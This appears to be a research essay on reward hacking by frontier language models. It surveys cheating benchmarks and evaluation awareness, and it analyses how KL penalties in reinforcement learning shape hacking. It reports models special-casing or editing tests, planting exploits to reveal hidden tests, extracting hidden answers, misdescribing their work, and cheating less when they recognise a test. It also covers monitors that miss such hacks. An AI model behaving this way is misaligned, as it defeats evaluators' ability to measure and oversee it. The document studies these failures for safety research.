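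Every frontier model in the study hacked at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 70% of the one-off tasks in *ImpossibleBench* and stood out for hacking in *EvilGenie*. Someone could therefore cite those two benchmarks to argue that Anthropic anchored this model weakly, or cite this study to argue the opposite.

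Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the opportunities to hack that each setting offers. Five of the eight settings have no code to special-case. In the two that use LiveCodeBench problems, a model submits a solution without access to the test file, so it can't edit the tests as Claude models tend to do. Those settings also included an option to bail out by default. The average depends on which eight settings the researchers chose, and a different selection could have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhere in the middle.

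The amount of reasoning also affects the hack rate. All the models tested at different effort settings hacked more at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. The two Claude models hacked as much or more with no reasoning. Comparing one model at high effort with another at low effort would mix the effect of reasoning effort with the difference between the models.

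The suite is more informative about training when it is used to compare two versions of the same model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, the later model was trained from the earlier one using reinforcement learning for reasoning (combined with another method in one pair). The later model hacked more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged across pairs, the increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding ones. Both versions faced the same tests, so the choice of tests can't explain the increase by itself, but it can exaggerate the increase because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to hack. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the KL penalty from those of the tasks, the rewards or the amount of training.

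### The models of 2026

Newer models have made hacking a problem for capability testing. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

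METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted hacks as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those runs. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It also noted that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often it observes cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

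In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from security tests in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any attempt to reach the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, even if it fails. All five models made such attempts, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

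Even if the runs were independent, a difference of less than about four points between two models could plausibly be due to chance. The highest and lowest rates clearly differ, but the order of models with similar rates means little. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate in METR's testing, but not among the five models here.

AISI used a language model to find the attempts and describes its rates as lower bounds. *ImpossibleBench* gives an idea of how much such monitors can miss, because every pass on its tasks is a known hack. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of hacks on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that it had kept an outdated setting for backward compatibility, when the task was to replace that setting. A monitor may also recognize one model's hacks better than another's.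 If AISI's monitor had caught 65% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 42% of Mythos Preview's, the true rate for both would have been about 19%. AISI refined its monitor and checked it against known examples, so it may do better than this, but ranking the models also requires it to catch the same share of each model's hacks.

Asking the models would not solve the problem, because they often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Their chains of thought also often contained no reasoning about the cheating.

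AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its hack rate, and infers that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behavior. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are few for detecting a trend, and Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally hacked more. The inference also doesn't single out the KL penalty. Training techniques include the choice of tasks, how well their scoring works, and any later correction, and AISI's results don't favor one of these over another.

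The widest gaps between models appear in the reward hacking test of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average, while two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

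The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, so the two models clearly behave differently on these scenarios. The small rates are harder to interpret, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Adding one more scenario with a loophole the model tends to exploit could raise its average several times over.

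According to Faisal, Gray Swan's test counts crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as well as exploiting a score. In one example, an agent had to free space in a shared cache of software builds and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The cause could be carelessness about other people's work, and nothing suggests that the agent learned this behavior from a flawed test suite in training. A model could score badly on such scenarios and still rarely tamper with tests.

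### When the model recognizes the test

All these rates are a less reliable guide to how a model behaves elsewhere if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

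The line doesn't forbid anything, so the model must have inferred what the benchmark would reward. Honest behavior after such a cue might even come from the same pursuit of scores that produces hacks elsewhere, since good conduct earns the score when the test measures conduct. The drop might also occur simply because the line reminds the model to consider its conduct.

A model may recognize a test without any such line, and that would already lower its ordinary rate. Suppose it recognizes the test in a fraction $q$ of runs and hacks at rate $h_1$ in those runs and $h_0$ in the others. An evaluator then measures

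$$h = q\,h_1 + (1-q)\,h_0$$

If the 7% observed with the added line is a fair estimate of $h_1$, and Fable 5.2 still hacks at the earlier version's rate of 57% when it suspects nothing, then recognizing the test in 46% of runs would lower its measured rate to 34%. That would account for the whole apparent improvement between versions. Nobody has measured $q$ for this environment, however, and a real improvement could equally have produced the same measured rate.

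peralice calls the work very tentative. It concerns one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested that this particular change would be the most telling. Other results from the same post point the same way, however. On a larger, unfinished benchmark of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it still exploited a flawed task from a public benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap, by moving an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed. It had also misdescribed some of its solutions, which at first led peralice to take real cheating for errors by the grader.

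InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 cheat at the same rate, 4.1%, on Gray Swan's test. On another benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheats three times as often as Fable 5.2. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model can still recognize an unfamiliar test by its style.

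Anthropic has looked for this kind of recognition inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, readers can't correct the other results for the effect.

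Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of being tested, and in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in honeypots. In their own suite, models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. They treat this rate as a lower bound on test awareness, since a model can recognize a test without saying so, and several developers reveal only part of the reasoning text or none of it.

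A low rate in a new model could therefore come from a strong KL penalty, better scoring in training, later honesty training, or the model recognizing the test. METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behavior, since they might have learned to evade detection.

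## What developers have disclosed about KL penalties

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published β, the KL penalty coefficient, for their reasoning models. Several developers of open models have published theirs, and their choices range from no penalty to a penalty that varies by subject. A published β would be better evidence of how strongly a company kept its model close to the reference model than any measured rate of reward hacking.

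### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers the model's training in about a page. Anthropic used human feedback and Constitutional AI, a technique in which written principles guide reinforcement learning, and taught the model to reason at length "via reinforcement learning". Neither this card nor OpenAI's card for o3 specifies the algorithm, the reference model or β.

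Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been trained with more than one β. Anthropic trained a preference model, which scores answers, to teach Claude when to refuse. Anthropic also tested six snapshots of Claude, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the released model. Training on preferences, on written principles and on coding tasks could each have had its own penalty, measured from a different snapshot.

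In *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI wrote that it is "not public knowledge if frontier labs use KL penalties". They think it plausible that labs do, because the penalty helps keep reasoning readable. In their experiments, the penalty changed what a model's chain of thought revealed about its hacks, so they think a company that claims not to train on the chain of thought should also disclose whether it uses a KL penalty.

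OpenAI and Anthropic both used KL penalties in earlier published work. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how training code implements the penalty, traces the usual PPO version to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. UK AISI notes that early work on Constitutional AI also included a penalty. Anthropic's use of Constitutional AI on Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't establish that this model had a KL penalty, because the name describes where the feedback comes from, and Anthropic could have dropped the penalty without renaming the technique. A penalty in that part of training would also be little evidence of one in reinforcement learning on code, where a model can learn to special-case tests.

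Reasoning models probably needed a different approach to the KL penalty because their answers are long. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO adds up the penalty over every token of an answer, which may discourage long answers. Suppose a model's drift averages 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.01. The penalty on a 500-token answer is then 0.05, which is small beside a reward of 1 for being correct. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the penalty is 2, which is more than the reward. OpenAI could have avoided this by lowering β, averaging the penalty over the length of the answer, or removing it, so its 2022 practice is a poor guide to what it did with o3.

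### What the open recipes contain

DeepSeek has disclosed a good deal, though its newer papers are less specific about the KL coefficient, β. R1's first reinforcement learning stage used the same KL settings as R1-Zero, with β = 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps. DeepSeek says it replaced the reference model because a model can move far from its first reference over thousands of training steps, and updating the reference balances room to explore against stability.

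*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if training converges before each replacement of the reference model, the *i*-th stretch has the same optimum as training against the original reference model with a penalty coefficient of β/*i*. R1-Zero's run had 26 stretches, so by the last one its coefficient of 0.001 would be equivalent to about 0.00004. Training may not have converged in the 400 steps between replacements, in which case the replacements weakened the constraint less. In that paper, resetting the reference model also gave better results than lowering β on the matching schedule, so the two methods are not interchangeable in practice.

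*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term in its training objective but doesn't give the value of its coefficient, β. DeepSeek found that the best strength for the penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some, such as mathematics. It trained specialist models in six domains, including programming and agentic coding, before combining their abilities in one model. The paper doesn't give the penalty's strength for either coding domain, where the opportunities for special-casing and test tampering are clearest.

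In V3.2, DeepSeek also corrected GRPO's approximation of the KL divergence to make training more stable. The old version could push extremely hard to restore tokens that the model had nearly abandoned. The correction also strengthens the pull back toward the reference model when a hack has become much more likely. Differentiating the new formula gives a pull equal to the logarithm of the probability ratio, as in PPO. For an answer that has become 500 times more likely, the pull is 6.2, compared with just under 1 in R1.

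V3.2 also stops dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. For a hack that is the only success among 16 answers, this lowers the advantage from 3.9 to 0.94, so the KL penalty at any given β is about four times as large relative to the advantage. Together, the two changes would make the penalty roughly 25 times as strong against such a hack at the same β. We still can't tell whether the penalty constrained V3.2 more than R1 without knowing V3.2's β.

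In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek states only that it trained the specialists using GRPO with settings close to those in its earlier work. A passage on numerical precision mentions "teacher and reference models", which suggests that DeepSeek kept the KL term. If so, it used a penalty without reporting β, which is a good reason not to infer anything from OpenAI's and Anthropic's silence.

DeepSeek produced the final V4 model by on-policy distillation, in which one student model learns to match more than ten specialists on text that the student writes. The training minimizes the KL divergence from the student to each specialist. The specialists have already been through reinforcement learning, so this does not keep the student close to a model from before that stage. If the coding specialist had learned to special-case tests, distillation would tend to teach the student to do the same.

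The Kimi models, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, have a moving anchor, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). That paper builds Kimi's training loss from the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-r(x,y)+b(x)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the current round and $b(x)$ is a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. Training tries to bring this quantity close to zero, so an answer becomes more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the baseline. The factor $1/\eta$ plays the part of β. UK AISI reasonably counts Kimi among the recipes with a KL-style penalty, but because $\pi_t$ changes every round, the penalty restrains each round's movement and puts no fixed limit on the total.

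DAPO removed the KL penalty in 2025, and several research groups have since done the same. *F-GRPO* (2026) omits it in its main runs. In a separate comparison of coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, the smaller one worked better. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. It sets the coefficient to 0 because the model must discover behaviours that its starting version rarely shows, such as answering at once, and a penalty would discourage them. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, also lists a coefficient of 0.

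Other groups kept the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, uses it to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs", which comes close to naming reward hacking as the reason. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task, so the paper gives its GRPO baseline a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04. Those experiments trained models from scratch and had no earlier model to use as a reference, so the penalty measures drift from the model that generated the latest samples.

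*EXPO* (2026) criticizes treating the KL penalty as simply on or off. Its method adjusts the penalty's strength to the model's accuracy on the current batch, weakening it when the model is failing and strengthening it when the model succeeds. This could be risky where tests have loopholes, because the penalty would be weakest on problems that the model can't solve honestly, which is where a hack gains the most reward.

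| Recipe | Date | KL penalty | β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Yes | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | January 2025 | Yes | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO | 2025 | No | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Varies by domain | Not given | Resets not specified |
| F-GRPO, main runs | February 2026 | No | 0 | None |
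| Target Policy Optimization, GRPO baseline | April 2026 | Yes | 0.04 | Latest sampling model |
| DeepTool | May 2026 | No | 0 | None |
| CatalyticMLLM | May 2026 | Yes | Above 0, value not given | Model after supervised fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V4, specialists | June 2026 | Probably | Not given | Resets not specified |
| Learning When to Think | August 2026 | No | 0 | None |
| Kimi, as described by other researchers | November 2026 | In effect | Not given | Replaced every round |

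The β column can't be used to rank the recipes by how firmly they anchor a model, because the effect of β also depends on the reference model, the scale of the advantages, and where the code applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that if a developer estimates the KL divergence by the plain log ratio and puts it in the loss instead of the reward, the penalty's average effect on the weights is zero. Such a recipe could have β = 1 and no anchoring. In the paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, runs that applied the penalty this way with β at 0.05 and 0.1 remained stable and performed much like runs with no penalty, but higher values made training unstable.

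They also found that incorrect versions of the penalty had spread to widely used public training libraries. A developer could therefore report in good faith using a KL penalty that did not work as intended. To judge how strongly OpenAI kept o3 close to its reference model, outsiders would need to know the penalty's formula and the schedule for replacing the reference model, as well as β.

### Why open recipes are a poor guide to closed ones

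The number of rows with β = 0 overstates how many groups have independently found the penalty unnecessary. *F-GRPO* and *Learning When to Think* both cite DAPO for the decision to drop it, and DAPO did not test the removal separately. The small comparison in *F-GRPO* and the one behind Lambert's terminal-agent recipe are better evidence because they include measurements of the alternatives, though neither involved a frontier model.

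Companies with large training runs may also have more reason than small research groups to keep the KL penalty. The *DeepTool* experiments used at most four GPUs. Large runs are often asynchronous, which means that some samples come from an older version of the model than the one being updated. In heavily asynchronous runs, *A Comedy of Estimators* found that a penalty with β = 0.005 could stabilize training that was unstable without it. It also found that higher values of β lowered benchmark scores in ordinary synchronous training, which is a reason to keep the penalty small.

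The published recipes are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to publish recipes that score well on benchmarks, and many of the open ones concentrate on mathematics, where a model has few ways to earn reward without solving the problem. A company that trains agents on large collections of software tasks faces more loopholes, so it may have chosen a stronger penalty. It may equally have decided to fix the tests and use little or no penalty. DeepSeek varied the penalty by domain, so even a company's setting for mathematics wouldn't reveal its setting for code.

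OpenAI or Anthropic could plausibly have used a small KL penalty or none, since competent developers have done both. I would not claim more than that, because the open recipes include no tested choice of penalty for the kind of training in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably learned to hack.

### Terse reasoning as a sign of drift

OpenAI has not published o3's KL settings, but the terse, fragmentary reasoning that METR saw in o3's records is indirect evidence about them. A reference model trained on ordinary prose gives high probability to the articles and verbs that o3 left out, so each omission adds to the KL divergence. With a large β, the penalty for writing in fragments would outweigh any reward gained from it. Because o3 wrote this way at length, its KL penalty was probably weak.

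UK AISI accepts the premise of this argument and warns that a model trained without the penalty might lose its readability. But it concludes that companies plausibly use a penalty, because they want readable reasoning. It does not apply the argument to o3.

The argument assumes that the reference model wrote in full sentences. If OpenAI started from a model that had already learned terse reasoning, fragments would have incurred almost no KL penalty at any β. Similarly, *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that R1-Zero might have mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from English and Chinese text. Long training can weaken the argument further if the developer keeps replacing the reference model, because the style can drift a little between replacements.

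Pressure to be brief could also produce fragments, since leaving out words that carry little information is an easy way to save tokens. DeepSeek applied a length penalty to reasoning and agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and in *DeepSeek-V4* it used different length penalties to produce different levels of reasoning effort. A KL penalty summed over the whole answer, as in PPO, adds to the pressure for brevity, so terse reasoning might even be a side effect of the KL penalty.

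The style of a model's reasoning reveals little about β, so readable reasoning doesn't prove that the KL penalty was strong either. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with β = 0.001 and the same schedule of reference resets, but R1's training also included fine-tuning and a reward for consistent language, and its reasoning was much easier to read. For the fine-tuning examples, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using their versions as a guide. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. In V3.2, DeepSeek found that limiting which tokens the model could sample, and applying the same limits in training, also helped keep the language consistent.

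Whether a model's reasoning mentions its hacks might be a more specific clue to a KL penalty than the reasoning's grammar. UK AISI found that models trained with a KL penalty more often hacked without mentioning it, so o3's open discussion of its hacks would be slight evidence that it was trained without one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid its use of leaked answers on multiple-choice questions, while often labelling its special cases in code. The clue therefore depends too much on the task to support a conclusion about how OpenAI or Anthropic trained these models.

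## What a KL penalty should do to a hack, calculated

We don't know β for o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but we can calculate what a given β should do to a hack because the penalized training objective has an exact solution. At that solution, β has surprisingly little influence on whether a model passes tests honestly or by hacking. The best argument that a missing penalty matters is based on how real training departs from this solution.

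### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt and treat every complete answer as one option. Training has to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximize the objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation, which uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

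$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If passing answers earn 1 and failing answers earn 0, the odds of any passing answer against any failing one grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

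The factor depends only on the reward. A hack and an honest solution that both pass therefore get the same factor, which cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hack})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{hack})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{honest})}\qquad\text{for every }\beta>0$$

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter. It raises the total probability of the answers the scoring program accepts, but leaves their proportions relative to each other as they were in the reference model. A smaller β makes the model pass more often without changing the share of its passes that are hacks.

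This holds for each prompt separately, so an average over prompts can still change. If hacks make up a larger share of passes on hard prompts, and training raises the pass rate most on those prompts, the hacks' share of all passes rises. In the small model that Li and colleagues studied, this effect alone would raise that share by 5.7 percentage points. An evaluator who pooled the results could mistake the rise for a growing preference for hacking.

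### A worked example

Suppose the reference model hacks a task with probability 0.0009. A passing answer earns a reward of 1, and β applies to the KL divergence of the whole answer. The reference model honestly solves a hard version of the task with probability 0.0001 and an easy version with probability 0.2.

At β = 0.2, the factor for passing answers is $e^5$, or about 148. On the hard task, this gives the hack a weight of 0.134 and the honest solution a weight of 0.015, while failing answers keep their weight of 0.999. Dividing by the total of 1.147 gives a hack probability of 12%. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

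| β | Hard task: hack | Hard task: honest success | Easy task: hack | Easy task: honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.29% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1.3% | 0.44% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 9.6% | 0.45% | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 10% | 0.45% | 99.6% |

The hack takes over the hard task when the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is large enough to make up for the hack's rarity. If the reference model hacks with probability $p$, this happens near

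$$\beta^*=\frac{1}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For p = 0.0009 the threshold is about 0.14, and at that value the model hacks 47% of the time. Rarity offers little protection because the threshold depends on the logarithm of p. Even a hack with a reference probability of one in a million has a threshold near β = 0.07.

Below the threshold, the hack rate depends on the difficulty of the task and hardly at all on β. At β = 0.02, the model hacks 200 times as often on the hard task as on the easy one, and lowering β to 0.001 would barely change either rate. A model trained with a single β can therefore have very different hack rates on different tasks, as o3 did in METR's tests.

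A large enough β would still keep the hack rare on the hard task, but it would have to be larger than most developers seem to use. Training can reinforce only the hacks that the model samples. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. A hack with a reference probability of one in 5.3 million should appear about once in such a run, and its threshold β is about 0.065. With a smaller β, any hack that the reference model was likely to produce during the run could become common on a hard task despite the penalty. The values disclosed in open recipes, such as 0.001 and 0.04, are below this threshold, although those recipes don't all apply the penalty in the form I have assumed here.

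### The price of a hack

We can also calculate how much reward the penalty takes away when a hack becomes common. Suppose training raises the hack's probability from 0.09% to 79%, two rates from an experiment described later among the other causes of hacking. If the remaining answers keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is

$$0.79\ln\frac{0.79}{0.0009}+0.21\ln\frac{0.21}{0.9991}\approx 5.0\text{ nats}$$

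At β = 0.02, the KL penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward. On the hard task, where the model otherwise almost always fails, the hack raises the average reward by about 0.79. The penalty would cancel that gain only at β ≈ 0.16.

Raising honest success on the hard task from 0.01% to 79% would take about 6.8 nats of KL divergence, more than learning the hack, because honest solutions start out even rarer than hacks. On problems that the reference model can barely solve, the penalty can therefore discourage honest progress more than it discourages the hack.

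### Why β values from different papers don't compare

These penalties are calculated on the assumption that β applies to the KL divergence of the whole answer. Tang and Munos point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) that this is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If a developer's code takes the mean instead, the penalty on a 1,000-token answer is a thousand times smaller. A reported β of 0.02 would then have the effect of 0.00002, and the penalty for the hack would reduce the reward by 0.0001 instead of 0.1.

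Averaging has this effect only if the reward still counts in full. If the code also averages the reward term over the same tokens, both terms shrink by the same factor and β keeps its relative strength.

Code that applies the KL penalty token by token can also distribute it differently across tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, for each token, the gradient of the whole-answer penalty counts the token's own divergence and all the divergence that follows. A token-level loss counts only the token's own. Suppose a model writes a command to open the scoring file and then makes several edits that the reference model would rarely make. The whole-answer penalty discourages the command because of those later edits, while the token-level penalty leaves them out when it adjusts the command's probability.

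*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a token-level penalty penalizes a model less for changing a few answer tokens than for changing a whole chain of reasoning. The paper studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, but the argument would also apply to special-casing, where a single line of code can return the expected value. There are exceptions, because one extremely improbable token can add more to the penalty than many slightly unusual ones.

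GRPO's common version of the penalty changes the optimum itself. Tang and Munos show that its gradient corresponds to the KL divergence with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). For a whole answer treated as one action, the optimum is then

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)}$$

where λ* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the hard task, this formula gives a hack probability of 45% at β = 0.5 and 72% at β = 0.2, compared with 0.7% and 12% for the usual divergence. Because the pull of GRPO's penalty never exceeds β, a rare hack takes over near β = 0.5 almost regardless of how rare it was.

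Answers with equal rewards still get equal factors under this version, so the ratio of hacks to honest successes stays the same. Tang and Munos add that the token-by-token form doesn't follow the gradient of either whole-answer divergence, so these figures are only a guide to what GRPO does. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, when GRPO's KL estimate was in the loss, training was stable, but when it was in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1.

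### Unbounded rewards and another divergence

A pass-or-fail reward limits what a hack can gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely without such a limit. This can happen when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but more likely than under any exponential distribution. A model can then raise its average reward without limit by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous scoring error, while adding almost nothing to the KL penalty and without improving its real performance.

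For example, suppose that under the reference model the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Getting the same gain from scores above a million adds about 0.00003 nats. The divergence needed for a given gain keeps shrinking as the scores get more extreme, so at any fixed β the policy can gain more reward than it loses to the penalty.

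Kwa and colleagues note that this failure can't happen when the reward is bounded, so it can't explain special-casing when tests give a reward of only 0 or 1. It could matter for tasks that reward speed, because tampering with a timer can make a program seem almost infinitely fast. But the developer would have to use the raw speed-up as the reward, and could avoid the problem by capping it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence:

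$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it grows much faster when a rare behavior becomes common. Going from 0.09% to 79% hacking gives a KL divergence of 5 nats but a χ² divergence of about 690. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true performance. The bound depends on the square root of χ² and on how well the score tracks the true goal under the reference model. With the penalty coefficient from their theorem, the hack on the hard task gains 0.79 of reward and incurs a penalty of 0.79, so it brings no net gain.

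The same penalty would also block honest learning on that task. Raising honest success from 0.01% to 79% would add 0.79 in reward but incur a penalty of about 2.4. Changing the divergence doesn't change the ratio of hacks to honest successes at the optimum either, because the probabilities of equally rewarded answers are still multiplied by the same factor.

In their language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. After training, the median true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer χ² for language models. It does show that removing regularization can be very harmful when the reward is a learned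 model, but this may not carry over to test suites, which have different flaws.

### When training misses the optimum

The exact solution requires β > 0. At β = 0, the objective has the same value however probability is divided among passing answers, so it doesn't favour the reference model's ratio. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to collapse onto one outcome to the expected-reward objective itself, and a KL penalty only counteracts that tendency.

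Li and colleagues give a formula for how this happens when each prompt has its own parameters. For two passing answers with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, on one of $N$ prompts with pass rate $V$, gradient training changes their ratio at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\frac{1}{N}(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

Without a KL penalty, training widens the lead of whichever passing answer starts out more common, until the model almost always passes. On the hard task, the hack starts out nine times as common as the honest solution. If each is a single answer with its own parameter, solving the equations shows that honest solutions fall from 10% of passes to well under 1%. On the easy task, the same process favours the honest solution, because it starts out more common.

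A model may also miss the optimum because it can't represent that distribution. On the easy task, the model would have to keep the honest solutions that pass and drop those that fail, but it may be unable to predict which will pass. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that with a small β such a model tends to collapse instead of keeping the reference mix, because any difference in pass rate counts $1/\beta$ times as much as an equal difference in KL divergence.

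This restores much of β's importance. Suppose the reference model tries the hack 0.09% of the time, honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the hack always passes, and training can change only how often the model tries each. The hack's advantage is 0.05 instead of 1, so the threshold for β falls from 0.14 to 0.05/ln(1/0.0009), or about 0.007. The trained model tries the hack 1.1% of the time at β = 0.02 but 95% of the time at β = 0.005. The threshold lies between values of β that developers have published, so the choice among them could determine whether a model hacks tasks it can usually solve.

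*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under the swapped divergence, a strategy whose reward exceeds every alternative's by at least 20β gets at least 95% of the probability, however rare it was in the reference model. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.02 is enough. Raising β doesn't fully solve the problem in practice. In *ARMOR* (2026), a larger β greatly reduced the penalized divergence, but the trained model still lost parts of the reference distribution.

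### How one loophole spreads across tasks

In a real model, the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so learning a hack on one task can change behavior on others. Li and colleagues studied this on a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. They trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, each with 100 possible two-digit answers.

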